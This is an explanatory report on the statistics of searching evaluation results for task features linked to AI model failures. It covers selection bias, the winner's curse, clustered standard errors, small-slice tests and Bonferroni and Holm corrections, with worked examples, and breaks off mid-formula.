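# Valid Inference After Searching for Explanations of AI Capability Gaps

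## Why the strongest pattern found in a search misleads

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks, such as mathematics questions or programming problems, with a rule that marks each task as solved or failed based on the model's answer. The overall score is a single number, but people who build or audit models usually also want to know which kinds of task the model fails. They could then train it on more of those tasks or warn users about them. To find out, they label the tasks and look for labels that are associated with failure.

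A feature is a yes/no property of a task, such as "needs more than three steps". A slice is the set of tasks that share a feature or a combination of features. The gap is the failure rate inside the slice minus the failure rate outside it. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 160 questions that each asked for a code hidden in a set of linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest, a gap of 57.5 percentage points. They had included the long chains on purpose, so there was a real explanation to find.

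Analysts usually don't know beforehand which features matter. A computer can try every label in a spreadsheet, and every combination of two or three, in a few seconds, and the analyst then reports whichever gap came out strongest. That gap is large partly because the analyst picked it for being large. This distortion, which comes from choosing what to report by looking at the results, is called selection bias. *Post-Selection Inference*, by Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner, quotes the statistician Harold Hotelling's 1940 warning against the "fallacies of selection among numerous results of that one which appears most significant".

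### An invented evaluation of 400 tasks

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model fails 160 of 400 tasks (40%). An analyst has labelled each task with 12 yes/no features, such as whether it needs more than three steps or includes a table, and then searches single features, pairs and triples for the slice with the most striking gap.

A candidate is any feature or combination of features that the search could report as an explanation. The 12 single features give 12 candidates, since the tasks without a feature have the same gap with the sign reversed and add nothing. The features also form 66 pairs, and each pair makes four slices because either feature can be present or absent, which adds 264 candidates. The 220 triples make eight slices each and add another 1,760. A spreadsheet with 12 columns therefore yields 2,036 candidates.

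The search ranks the gaps by their distance from zero in standard errors, so that tiny slices do not win on noise alone. The winner is a pair: tasks that need more than three steps and also include a table. There are 100 such tasks and the model fails 54 of them. It fails 106 of the other 300, or 35.3%, so the gap is 18.7 points. If the pair had nothing to do with failure, both groups would share the overall failure rate of 40%, and the standard error of the gap would be

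$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{300}\right)} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 points. The observed gap is about 3.3 times that. This ratio is the z statistic, and a z of 3.3 corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.001. An analyst who stopped here would write that the model struggles with multi-step table problems (p = 0.001), and most readers would believe it.

### What the p-value leaves out

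A p-value is calculated by assuming a null hypothesis, here that the pair is unrelated to failure. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) informally define a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the observed one. For the invented pair, if the null hypothesis is true, a gap of 18.7 points or more in either direction should appear in about one evaluation in a thousand. This does not mean there is a one in a thousand chance that the pair is unrelated to failure. Wasserstein and Lazar state that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or the size or importance of an effect.

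The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to a pair that the analyst named before looking at any failures. This analyst instead picked the strongest of 2,036 candidates. The relevant probability is how often a search of this size, through features unrelated to failure, would produce a winner at least this strong. That probability is larger, possibly much larger, and the calculation of z does not account for it. Kuchibhotla and colleagues note that classical theory assumes the analyst fixes the hypotheses before seeing the data. When the data determine which hypothesis gets tested, the hypothesis is itself random, and the usual error rates need not hold.

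Suppose no candidate is related to failure, a situation known as the complete null. Each candidate still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives the expected number of false positives as the number of tests times the threshold. Here that is 2,036 × 0.05, or about 100 false positives on average.

The chance of getting at least one false positive is harder to state. For k independent tests at level α it is 1 − (1 − α)^k, which *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* works out as 5% for one test and 40% for ten. For 2,036 independent tests it would be almost 100%. The formula does not strictly apply to the invented candidates, which are not independent because every triple's slice sits inside the slices of three pairs. This overlap leaves the average at 100 false positives but makes them cluster, so one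 evaluation might produce a handful and another several hundred.

Far smaller searches can mislead too. *Current misconception 3*, a 2011 article on subgroup results in medicine, describes a demonstration from the ISIS-2 trial, which tested aspirin on more than 17,000 heart attack patients. Over the first month, 804 patients on aspirin died, against 1,016 on placebo. To show how unreliable subgroup results are, the investigators split the patients by astrological birth sign. Aspirin appeared to do nothing for those born under Libra or Gemini (150 deaths against 147) and to halve mortality among Capricorns. This search covered only 12 subgroups and no combinations. Nobody would withhold aspirin because of a patient's birth sign, since the explanation is implausible. False explanations of AI failures are harder to dismiss, because "multi-step problems with tables" sounds like a plausible weakness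 for a model, as would many of the other 2,035 candidates.

Wasserstein and Lazar conclude that p-values picked out of many analyses are essentially uninterpretable unless the reader knows how many analyses there were and how the researcher chose among them. They add that the problem can arise without formal testing. An analyst who plots the failure rate for each of the 12 features and tests only the one with the tallest bar has run one test but searched 12 candidates.

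Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, accepts the danger but objects to blaming the p-value, since every statistical summary has the same weakness once someone has selected it. The paper's example is a study that examined eight associations between influenza vaccination during pregnancy and autism in the child. The study's abstract highlighted the association for the first trimester, whose 95% confidence interval excluded "no effect". After a correction for the eight associations, the p-value was well above 5%. Benjamini also observes that researchers tend to take selection seriously when they screen thousands of possible findings and to ignore it when they screen dozens or hundreds. Trying combinations of three features moves an evaluation with 12 features from the smaller kind of study to the larger.

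There is some direct evidence that ignoring selection leads to findings that do not replicate. In a large psychology project, other teams tried to replicate the main result of each of 100 published papers. Benjamini reports that 22 of the originally significant results lost significance when adjusted for the number of inferences in each paper (72 on average), and 21 of those 22 had failed to replicate.

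### Two error rates for a whole search

Correcting for a search means making a promise about the whole set of candidates, which statisticians call the family. (Fixing that set properly takes some care of its own.) Let R be the number of candidates that the analyst reports as explanations, and V the number of those that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, compare two promises:

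$$\text{familywise error rate} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = E\left[\frac{V}{R}\right],$$

where V/R counts as zero if the analyst reports nothing. The familywise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false explanation. The false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in that paper, is the expected share of false explanations among those reported. If an analyst reports 20 slices and two are false, that is a familywise error, exactly as it would be if all 20 were false. For the false discovery rate it contributes a share of 10%.

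Under the complete null, where no candidate is real, the false discovery rate equals the familywise rate. Every report is then false, so V/R equals one whenever the analyst reports anything, and its average is the chance of reporting something. When some candidates are real, a list with a false report may also contain true ones, so V/R can be below one and the false discovery rate is at most as large as the familywise rate. A procedure that limits only the false discovery rate can therefore be less strict, and it will usually have more power, meaning a better chance of detecting real gaps.

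Whether an analyst should control the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate depends on how the report will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg argue that the familywise rate matters when one wrong inference is enough to make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is a comparison of several new treatments with a standard one, where doctors will adopt a single treatment from among the apparent winners. A lab that names one cause of its model's failures and devotes a training run to fixing it is in much the same position. Benjamini and Hochberg's main case for the false discovery rate is screening, for example of chemicals that might become drugs. Screeners want as many leads as possible and can tolerate some false ones, as long as these do not overwhelm the confirmatory work that follows. Similarly, an evaluation team that hands 30 suspicious slices to colleagues, who will write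 fresh tasks for each, can tolerate three false leads.

The false discovery rate is an average over a list and does not apply to any single item on it. Repantis and colleagues note that filtering a list with a controlled false discovery rate does not automatically preserve that control for the items that remain. An analyst who screens at 10% and then puts the top slice in a headline therefore cannot claim a 10% error rate for the headline. If the analyst's rule is to report at most one candidate, V/R, the proportion of reported findings that are false, can only be zero or one. The false discovery rate then equals the family-wise error rate, so the analyst does not have to choose between them. This applies to the invented pair as long as the analyst means to present it alone.

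### Why the selected gap is also too big

Even when a reported explanation is real, the search tends to overstate its size. An observed gap is the true gap plus sampling error, so a search for the largest observed gap favours candidates whose error happened to be positive. This is usually called the winner's curse.

The invented evaluation has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a gap has to reach about 11 points before its p-value falls below 0.05. If the true gap for the pair were 10 points and an analyst reported only significant gaps, every gap reported would overstate the true one, and the reported gaps would average about 15 points. A search can also produce a large gap where there is no real effect. If 12 features, each covering 100 tasks, had no connection with failure and their gaps varied independently, the largest of the 12 gaps would still average about 9 points. That average rises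 with more candidate features and falls with more tasks.

Kuchibhotla and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation. They generated an outcome with no relationship to any of three variables, so the true effects were zero. They then let a standard stepwise procedure choose which variables to keep, and recorded the estimated effect of the first variable only in the runs that kept it. The recorded estimates formed two clusters, one on each side of zero, because the procedure kept the variable only when its estimate happened to be far from zero. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani and Bastani (2026) found that methods that use a fitted model to predict how much a new decision rule would improve outcomes produce stable estimated gains of around 60% even when the true effect is zero.

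The clearest figures for language models come from Repantis and colleagues, who measured gaps on one part of their data and again on tasks not used for selection. On questions from LongBench v2, a public benchmark of long-document tasks, 20 of 34 candidate slices had a gap of at least 10 points in the first part. One of those 20 also had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. The model failed 36 points less often inside that slice than outside it; on the fresh tasks, the difference was 5 points. Repantis and colleagues note that this is consistent with an exaggerated first estimate but does not prove that the true gap is zero. Even the long-chain gap they had planted measured 67 points on the half of the questions used for selection and 48 on the other half, though with 80 questions in each half, some of that drop could be noise.

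Correcting the p-value does not shrink the estimate. Even if the invented pair matters, 18.7 points probably overstates how much, and lowering that figure requires separate methods.

### How rarely benchmark papers test anything

Correcting for a search requires a statistical test to correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how often papers that introduce benchmarks for language models use such tests. A keyword search and an automated screen narrowed 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024, to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. Of those 445, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

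The figure is approximate because most articles had one primary reviewer, and agreement on the 46 that two people reviewed was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that the other 84% did not necessarily report noise. Many of the differences they reported may well be real, but readers cannot tell which.

Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, where practice does not look much better. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, reviewed recent charts from AI developers and found that many had no error bars. Those with error bars mostly showed one standard error either way, often without a label. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time. The only exception Arawjo found was METR, an organisation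 that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete and plots 95% intervals.

None of this measures how many analysts correct for a search, though the share can hardly exceed the share who test at all. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers search their models' errors for correlations with properties that the benchmark was not meant to measure, as the invented analyst did with 12 features. None of the three items on their checklist for that step mentions correcting for the number of properties tried.

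## Setting up the search: candidates, null hypotheses and independent units

The 2,036 candidates in the invented evaluation were easy to count because the analyst had 12 columns and one rule for combining them. In most real searches, the candidates are harder to count. Before correcting for the search, the analyst has to decide what the search could have reported, what it means for a candidate to be unrelated to failure, and how much independent evidence the tasks provide. Even a good correction will not fix a mistake in any of these decisions.

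### What belongs in the family

The family consists of every candidate that the analyst would have reported if its gap had been large enough, including candidates that never reached a draft. If the analyst looks at "includes a table", sees no gap and deletes the column, that candidate still counts, because the analyst would have kept it if the gap had been large.

Trying alternative cutoffs also adds candidates. "Needs more than three steps" is a yes/no feature made from a number, and the analyst could have cut at two, four, five or six steps instead. An analyst who tries all five cutoffs and keeps the strongest has searched five versions of that feature. With the 11 other features, and at most one version of the step count in any combination, the family grows from 2,036 candidates to 3,976, even though the write-up would still list 12 features.

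An exclusion shrinks the family only if the analyst would have excluded the same candidates had the model failed different tasks. Ignoring slices with fewer than 20 tasks meets this condition, as does stopping at pairs, which would leave 276 candidates.

Candidate explanations are harder to count when a language model suggests them. Suppose an analyst shows a language model a batch of failed tasks, asks what they have in common and gets back five suggestions. The family of hypotheses is larger than five, because it includes the suggestions that other failures would have prompted, and nobody can list those. The analyst can avoid this problem by asking for suggestions from the task texts alone, without the outcomes, and adding them to the spreadsheet like any other columns. Alternatively, the analyst can test the suggestions only on tasks whose outcomes the language model never saw.

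### What slice-finding tools correct for

Several tools automate the search. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which looks for slices of tabular data where a classifier does badly. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) does the same for datasets too large for one machine, and describes an earlier system, SliceLine. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for slices where a classifier ranks cases unusually well or badly. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) offers a toolbox aimed at medical imaging. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models and looks for kinds of text that one predicts better than the other.

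| Tool | Source of candidates | Protection against chance findings |
|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | Adds one condition at a time, without subdividing slices already reported | Alpha-investing, which spends an error budget test by test, on slices above a minimum effect size |
| SliceLine | Searches combinations with linear algebra | None |
| AutoSlicer | Combines up to three conditions by default | A separate p-value for each slice |
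| SubROC | Searches combinations on one part of the data | Randomisation tests on another part, with a false discovery rate correction |
| meval | Combines attributes up to a depth and minimum group size that the user sets | Permutation tests with a familywise correction |
| BehaviorBox | Learns groups of words from text and both models' probabilities | Thresholds on the size of the difference |

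Slice Finder corrects for multiple testing, but only after filtering the slices. It computes an effect size for each slice (the difference in average loss, in standard deviations), discards slices below a threshold and tests the rest on the same data. In the invented evaluation, a similar filter might keep only slices of 100 tasks with a gap of at least 10 points. About 4% of slices unrelated to failure would get through, all with one-sided p-values below 0.04, so a test at the 5% level would find every one of them significant. The discarded slices therefore belong in the family that the error budget covers. Slice Finder also lets users adjust the effect-size threshold with a slider, and a user who moves it until the list looks interesting has searched under every setting along the way.

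AutoSlicer counts a slice as significant when its p-value falls below a threshold, 0.01 by default, regardless of how many slices it has tried. On the OpenML Electricity dataset, an exhaustive search through 30,000 candidates produced 317 significant slices. If none of the candidates reflected a real difference in performance, about 300 would still have p-values below 0.01. The comparison is rough, because the 317 include only slices where the model did worse and leave out slices nested inside others on the list. Still, a reader can't tell how many of the 317 are real.

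Siegl and colleagues ran a plain search on five datasets with each of two standard ranking measures, then tested the top five slices from each search on data the search had not used. Five of the 50 slices passed. In seven of the ten searches, the top slices averaged fewer than 30 cases, close to the minimum of 20. A search that also rewarded larger and more balanced slices did much better on big datasets. On census data, 99 of its top 100 slices passed under one measure. Under the same measure, none of 41 passed on the smallest dataset, which had 690 cases.

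The familywise correction in meval is valid only if the user fixes the depth and minimum size first, because those settings define the family of tests. Sutariya and Petersen warn against inspecting the results before choosing which subgroups to test, which is known as HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known").

The candidates are hardest to count in BehaviorBox. Tjuatja and Neubig trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each input into a few reusable components, on numerical representations of words and the probabilities that the two models gave those words. They weighted the probabilities to make up 70% of the input's magnitude, so the outcomes shaped the candidates. A language model then named the resulting groups. The family of candidates is not just the autoencoder's 3,000 components, since other outcomes would have produced other components. Tjuatja and Neubig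 checked eight of their findings on fresh text that two of the models generated, and six were significant at 5%. Three of those six had p-values of 0.02 or 0.03, which would not be significant after a familywise correction for eight tests.

### A library of features

A family of candidate explanations is easiest to define when it comes from a list of features that existed before the evaluation ran. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) built such a list for coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running code. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each task against a fixed rubric, with criteria such as the complexity of the required fix and how easily someone could verify it. An agent running on GPT-5.4 explored and graded the code repository. This produced 28 features: 15 about the problem statement, eight about the repository, three about the tests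 and two about the reference solution. They used the same 15 of these 28 features in most experiments.

Those 15 features help predict failure. Ge and colleagues used them to predict which tasks agents would solve on four coding benchmarks, testing only on tasks the predictor had not trained on. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. The features reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate.

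Ge and colleagues picked the 15 features by hand for being consistently useful, using a different random split of the tasks from the one behind their reported results. Both splits use the same tasks, so some of those outcomes probably influenced the choice. This is not a problem for an analyst who applies all 15 to a new evaluation. The length of the list matters more. If each feature has a single yes/no cutoff, 28 features give 27,748 singles, pairs and triples, and 15 give 4,075.

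Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried a similar approach on 17 agent benchmarks with 5,230 tasks and got more modest results. Their features included how uncertain other language models were when reading a worked line of reasoning about the task. They measured the rank correlation between predicted difficulty and difficulty estimated from agents' actual results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.399 with all the features and 0.086 with task length alone. On benchmarks the predictor had not trained on, it was only 0.225 with all the features. A library that explains failures on one benchmark may therefore explain much less on another.

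### Unrelated to failure, or unrelated once other features are fixed

Every candidate in the family needs a null hypothesis, and there are two common ones. Write Y = 1 when the model fails a task, and X<sub>j</sub> = 1 when the task has feature j. The marginal null hypothesis is that the failure rate is the same with and without the feature:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_j = 1) = P(Y=1 \mid X_j = 0).$$

The conditional null hypothesis is that feature j adds nothing to what the other features, written X<sub>−j</sub>, already predict:

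$$P(Y=1 \mid X_j, X_{-j}) = P(Y=1 \mid X_{-j}).$$

Suppose that two of the features in the invented evaluation are "legal subject matter" and "long", and that the model fails 49 of the 100 legal tasks and 111 of the other 300. The gap is 12 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.03. Splitting the tasks by length gives a different picture:

| | Legal tasks failed | Other tasks failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
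| Short tasks | 5 of 20 (25%) | 45 of 180 (25%) | 0 points |
| Long tasks | 44 of 80 (55%) | 66 of 120 (55%) | 0 points |
| All tasks | 49 of 100 (49%) | 111 of 300 (37%) | 12 points |

Legal tasks fail more often because 80% of them are long, compared with 40% of other tasks. If these were the true rates, the marginal null hypothesis would be false and the conditional one true. Conversely, if legal tasks were harder at every length but mostly short, the two effects could cancel and leave no gap in the bottom row.

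The null hypothesis to test depends on who will use the result. A law firm deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know the 49% figure, whatever the reason for it, while a developer deciding whether to collect legal training data needs to know that legal tasks are no harder than other tasks of the same length.

Krsteski and Meyer found a real case of this confusion. They gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, so all tasks in the same benchmark had the same estimate. This still achieved an AUC of 0.806, because some benchmarks are harder than others and some agents are stronger than others. They responded by standardising difficulty within each benchmark. Similarly, when an analyst pools several benchmarks, a feature such as "involves a web browser" will show a gap whenever the web benchmark is a hard one. In one of Sutariya and Petersen's case studies, a skin-lesion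 classifier's accuracy differed significantly between patient groups. The differences apparently came mainly from how common malignant lesions were in each group, since a measure of ranking quality that does not depend on that rate showed no significant differences.

A pair of attributes can show a gap that comes from only one of them. In the invented evaluation, the winning pair, multi-step tasks with a table, has a gap of 18.7 points, and the number of steps could account for all of it. Siegl and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting from each slice's score the best score of any broader slice that contains it. The comparison in meval does not reduce it, because the comparison cases differ from the group being tested on every attribute. Here those cases are tasks with three steps or fewer and no table, so an effect of step count alone would appear in full as an effect of the pair.

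Neither null hypothesis is about causes. Rejecting the conditional one shows only that the recorded features don't fully explain the gap. If a hurried contractor wrote most of the legal tasks and nobody recorded who wrote what, sloppy wording would look like legal difficulty among tasks of any length. Holding features fixed can also hide a cause. If legal tasks are long because contracts are long, length is one way the subject makes them hard, and comparing tasks of equal length removes that part of the subject's effect. Ge and colleagues describe their experiments as predictive and suggest testing for causes by constructing tasks that differ in only one respect.

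### What counts as one observation

The standard error of 5.7 points for the winning pair assumes 400 independent tasks. Suppose the evaluation used 100 documents, with four tasks about each. A model that misreads a document will tend to fail all four tasks, so the fourth failure provides little information beyond the first three. Coding tasks from the same repository raise the same problem.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. Let s<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the model fails task i and 0 otherwise, let s̄ be the overall failure rate, let d<sub>i</sub> be s<sub>i</sub> minus that rate, and let n be the number of tasks. Then

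$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } i<j \text{ from one document}} d_i \, d_j,$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum runs over every pair of tasks that share a document. A pair adds to the total when both tasks fail or both succeed, and subtracts from it when they differ. If tasks from one document are uncorrelated, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary formula holds. If they always share an outcome, each document counts as one observation.

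The winning slice has 100 tasks, four from each of 25 documents, and the model fails 54 of them. Suppose it fails all four tasks from eight documents, three from each of five, two from each of two, one from each of three, and none from the other seven. The ordinary standard error of the failure rate, which treats the tasks as independent, is 5.0 points, or 0.00251 when squared as a proportion. Accounting for pairs of tasks from the same document adds 0.00425, which gives a clustered standard error of √0.00676, or 8.2 points. The 100 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. If the other 300 tasks cluster as strongly, the standard error of the gap rises from 5.7 to 9.3 points, z falls from 3.3 to 2.0, and the p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.045, before any correction for the search.

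This calculation assumes that every document lies wholly inside or outside the slice. When tasks about one document fall on both sides, part of their shared difficulty cancels in the gap, so the penalty is smaller.

The size of the adjustment varies a lot between real benchmarks, even those of the same type, so an analyst has to compute it. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which also has several questions about each passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages, it nearly doubled.

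Repeated runs of the same task also form a cluster. If an analyst runs the model five times on each of the 400 tasks and treats the 2,000 results as independent, the standard error of the gap falls from 5.7 to 2.5 points. If the model gave the same answer every time, z would rise from 3.3 to 7.4 without any new information. Miller advises averaging the runs of each task and computing the standard error across tasks. Repeated runs still help, because they average out the randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

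Results from several models tested on the same tasks are not independent either. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that frontier models' scores on individual questions correlate at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular benchmarks. If three models all fail the same multi-step table tasks, these are not three independent confirmations, because an error in the answer key would produce the same agreement. Tests that shuffle outcomes have the same problem, so the shuffle has to preserve how tasks, runs and models are grouped.

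### Which population the conclusion concerns

The right unit also depends on what the analyst wants to claim. If the claim is only about these 400 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. The only uncertainty is whether the model would fail the same tasks again, and repeated runs can measure that.

Most claims, such as "This model struggles with multi-step table problems", also cover tasks that nobody has written yet. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen population of possible questions, and the standard errors above rest on that assumption. If a benchmark's authors chose documents and then wrote tasks about them, the documents are the random draw and therefore the independent units. Few benchmarks are random samples, though, and the inference covers tasks that similar authors would write in a similar way, which may differ from the tasks that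 users bring.

"Language models struggle with multi-step table problems" is a claim about a population of models, so each model is one observation. Testing six models on 400 tasks each still gives only six observations. If the six models come from two developers, there are probably fewer than six independent observations, since models from one developer tend to share data and training methods.

### Small slices

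Ranking gaps by z keeps tiny slices from ranking high by chance only when the gap is approximately normally distributed, and in small slices it often isn't. Suppose a stronger model fails 20 of the 400 tasks, and four of those failures fall in a slice of 10 tasks. The failure rate is 40% in the slice and 4% elsewhere, which gives a z of 5.1. Under the normal approximation, the p-value is about 3 in 10 million, which would remain significant after almost any correction for 2,036 candidates.

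Fisher's exact test holds the 20 failures fixed and calculates the share of all possible sets of 10 tasks that would contain four or more of them. That share is 0.0008, roughly 3,000 times the p-value from the normal approximation. With 2,036 candidates, one or two p-values that small could easily occur by chance. The normal approximation is least accurate when failures are rare and slices are small, and a search through triples of features produces many such slices.

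Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in confidence intervals. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They simulated 80,000 evaluations of three to 100 questions with known true success rates, and checked how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed data, also contained it too rarely.

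The usual interval breaks down when all the outcomes agree. If the model fails all 12 tasks in a slice, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that rate. Here it runs from 76% to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, runs from 74% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts with all failure rates equally likely runs from 75% to nearly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single rate, since Clopper–Pearson tends to be wider than necessary.

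They recommend Bayesian intervals for a gap, which is a difference between two groups. Fisher's test keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, but it is conservative in small samples and so will miss some real gaps. They deliberately give no minimum sample size for the normal approximation, because the size needed depends on the data.

Clustered data are even harder to analyze when samples are small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered formula also produced intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster performed well at every sample size. *HiBayES*, a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), fits models of this kind to data from several AI systems at once, with runs grouped within tasks and tasks within subject areas. UK AISI describes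 it as scaling to more models or benchmarks without statistical adjustments. That applies to comparisons within one statistical model that the analyst has specified in advance, but not to a feature added because a search had already found a large gap there.

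## Correcting by count: Bonferroni, Holm and false discovery rate procedures

An analyst who has settled on a family of candidates and calculated a p-value for each can correct for the search by counting the candidates. Under the Bonferroni correction, the analyst divides the acceptable error rate, α, by the number of candidates, m, and reports only candidates with a p-value of α/m or less.

The proof takes two steps. If m<sub>0</sub> of the candidates have true null hypotheses, then

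$$P(V \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{true nulls}} P\!\left(p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\right) \;\le\; m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The first inequality is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. The second holds because, under a true null hypothesis, a valid p-value falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t. Neither step depends on how the candidates are related, so the familywise error rate stays at or below α even if they overlap, exclude each other or are exact copies.

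This generality makes the correction stricter than some searches need. If none of the 2,036 candidates in the invented evaluation were related to failure, a 5% correction would produce a false report 4.9% of the time with independent candidates and 0.0025% of the time with 2,036 copies of one column. Searches through overlapping combinations fall in between, and permutation methods can recover some of the lost power by measuring the overlap.

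The proof requires valid p-values and a complete count. Dividing the significance threshold by 2,036 does not correct an invalid p-value, such as one that the normal approximation can give for a very small slice. The count must include every hypothesis that the data could have led the analyst to select, a set that Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, call the "universe".

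### What the correction costs

For 2,036 candidates the threshold is 0.05/2,036, or about 0.000025, which corresponds to a z of about 4.2. The winning pair, with a z of 3.3 (p = 0.00097), falls well short. With 100 tasks in the slice, the gap would have to be 23.9 points rather than 18.7. The required gap depends on the size of the search:

| What the analyst searched | Candidates | Largest p-value that passes | Smallest gap that passes (100-task slice) |
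|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, named in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 11.1 points |
| Single features | 12 | 0.0042 | 16.2 points |
| 20 combinations, named in advance | 20 | 0.0025 | 17.1 points |
| Singles and pairs | 276 | 0.00018 | 21.2 points |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 2,036 | 0.000025 | 23.9 points |
| The same, with five cutoffs for step count | 3,976 | 0.000013 | 24.7 points |

The pair would have passed if the analyst had listed it among 20 combinations before seeing any outcomes. The model's failures would be the same, but a striking gap could have arisen by chance in 20 combinations instead of 2,036.

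As the family grows, the required gap rises steeply at first and then slowly. Nearly doubling the family from 2,036 to 3,976 candidates adds less than a point, so an analyst who is unsure whether some candidates belong in a large family loses little by including them. Most of the increase in the required gap comes from searching combinations at all. If the pair's true gap were 18.7 points, an evaluation of this size would detect it at the 2,036-candidate threshold about one time in five.

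### Holm's procedure and unequal weights

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, introduced a procedure that has more power than Bonferroni's and still controls the familywise error rate at α. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before that one are reported as significant.

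This still controls the familywise error rate, again under any dependence. When the procedure first rejects a true null hypothesis, every earlier rejection was correct, so there were at most m − m<sub>0</sub> of them, and the threshold at that step is at most α/m<sub>0</sub>. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m<sub>0</sub> true nulls to have a p-value of α/m<sub>0</sub> or less, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most α. Hommel (1988) derives the same procedure by applying Bonferroni tests to subsets of the hypotheses. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that, under a simple monotonicity condition, an analyst can also turn other single-step familywise corrections into step-by-step ones.

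With four candidates and p-values of 0.001, 0.014, 0.020 and 0.040, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four pass. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better, and suggest that researchers neglected it because it is usually described in terms of rejecting hypotheses rather than adjusting p-values. The gain is small when there are many candidates. After ten rejections among 2,036 candidates, the threshold is only half a percent higher. In the invented evaluation, Holm's method rejects nothing because the smallest p-value fails the first threshold.

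Unequal weights make more difference. The union bound does not require every candidate to get the same share of α, only that the shares add up to no more than α. An analyst who thinks simple explanations are more plausible, or more useful, can therefore give them more. One possible split of 0.05 is:

| Candidates | Share of α | Threshold for each | Smallest gap that passes (100-task slice) |
|---|---|---|---|
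| 12 single features | 0.025 | 0.0021 | 17.4 points |
| 264 pairs | 0.015 | 0.000057 | 22.8 points |
| 1,760 triples | 0.010 | 0.0000057 | 25.7 points |

A single feature now needs a gap of 17.4 points instead of 23.9, while a triple needs 1.8 points more than before. The winning pair still fails, and it would fail even if the analyst gave the whole 0.05 to pairs, since the threshold for each pair would be 0.05/264, or 0.00019. The analyst has to choose the weights before seeing the outcomes, because moving weight towards the winner afterwards is another way of searching.

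### Slices too small to count

Some slices could never pass, whatever the model did. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of failures as given, so the strongest evidence a slice of x tasks can provide is for the model to fail all of them. With n failures among N tasks, the one-sided p-value for that result is

$$\Psi(x) = \binom{n}{x} \Big/ \binom{N}{x}.$$

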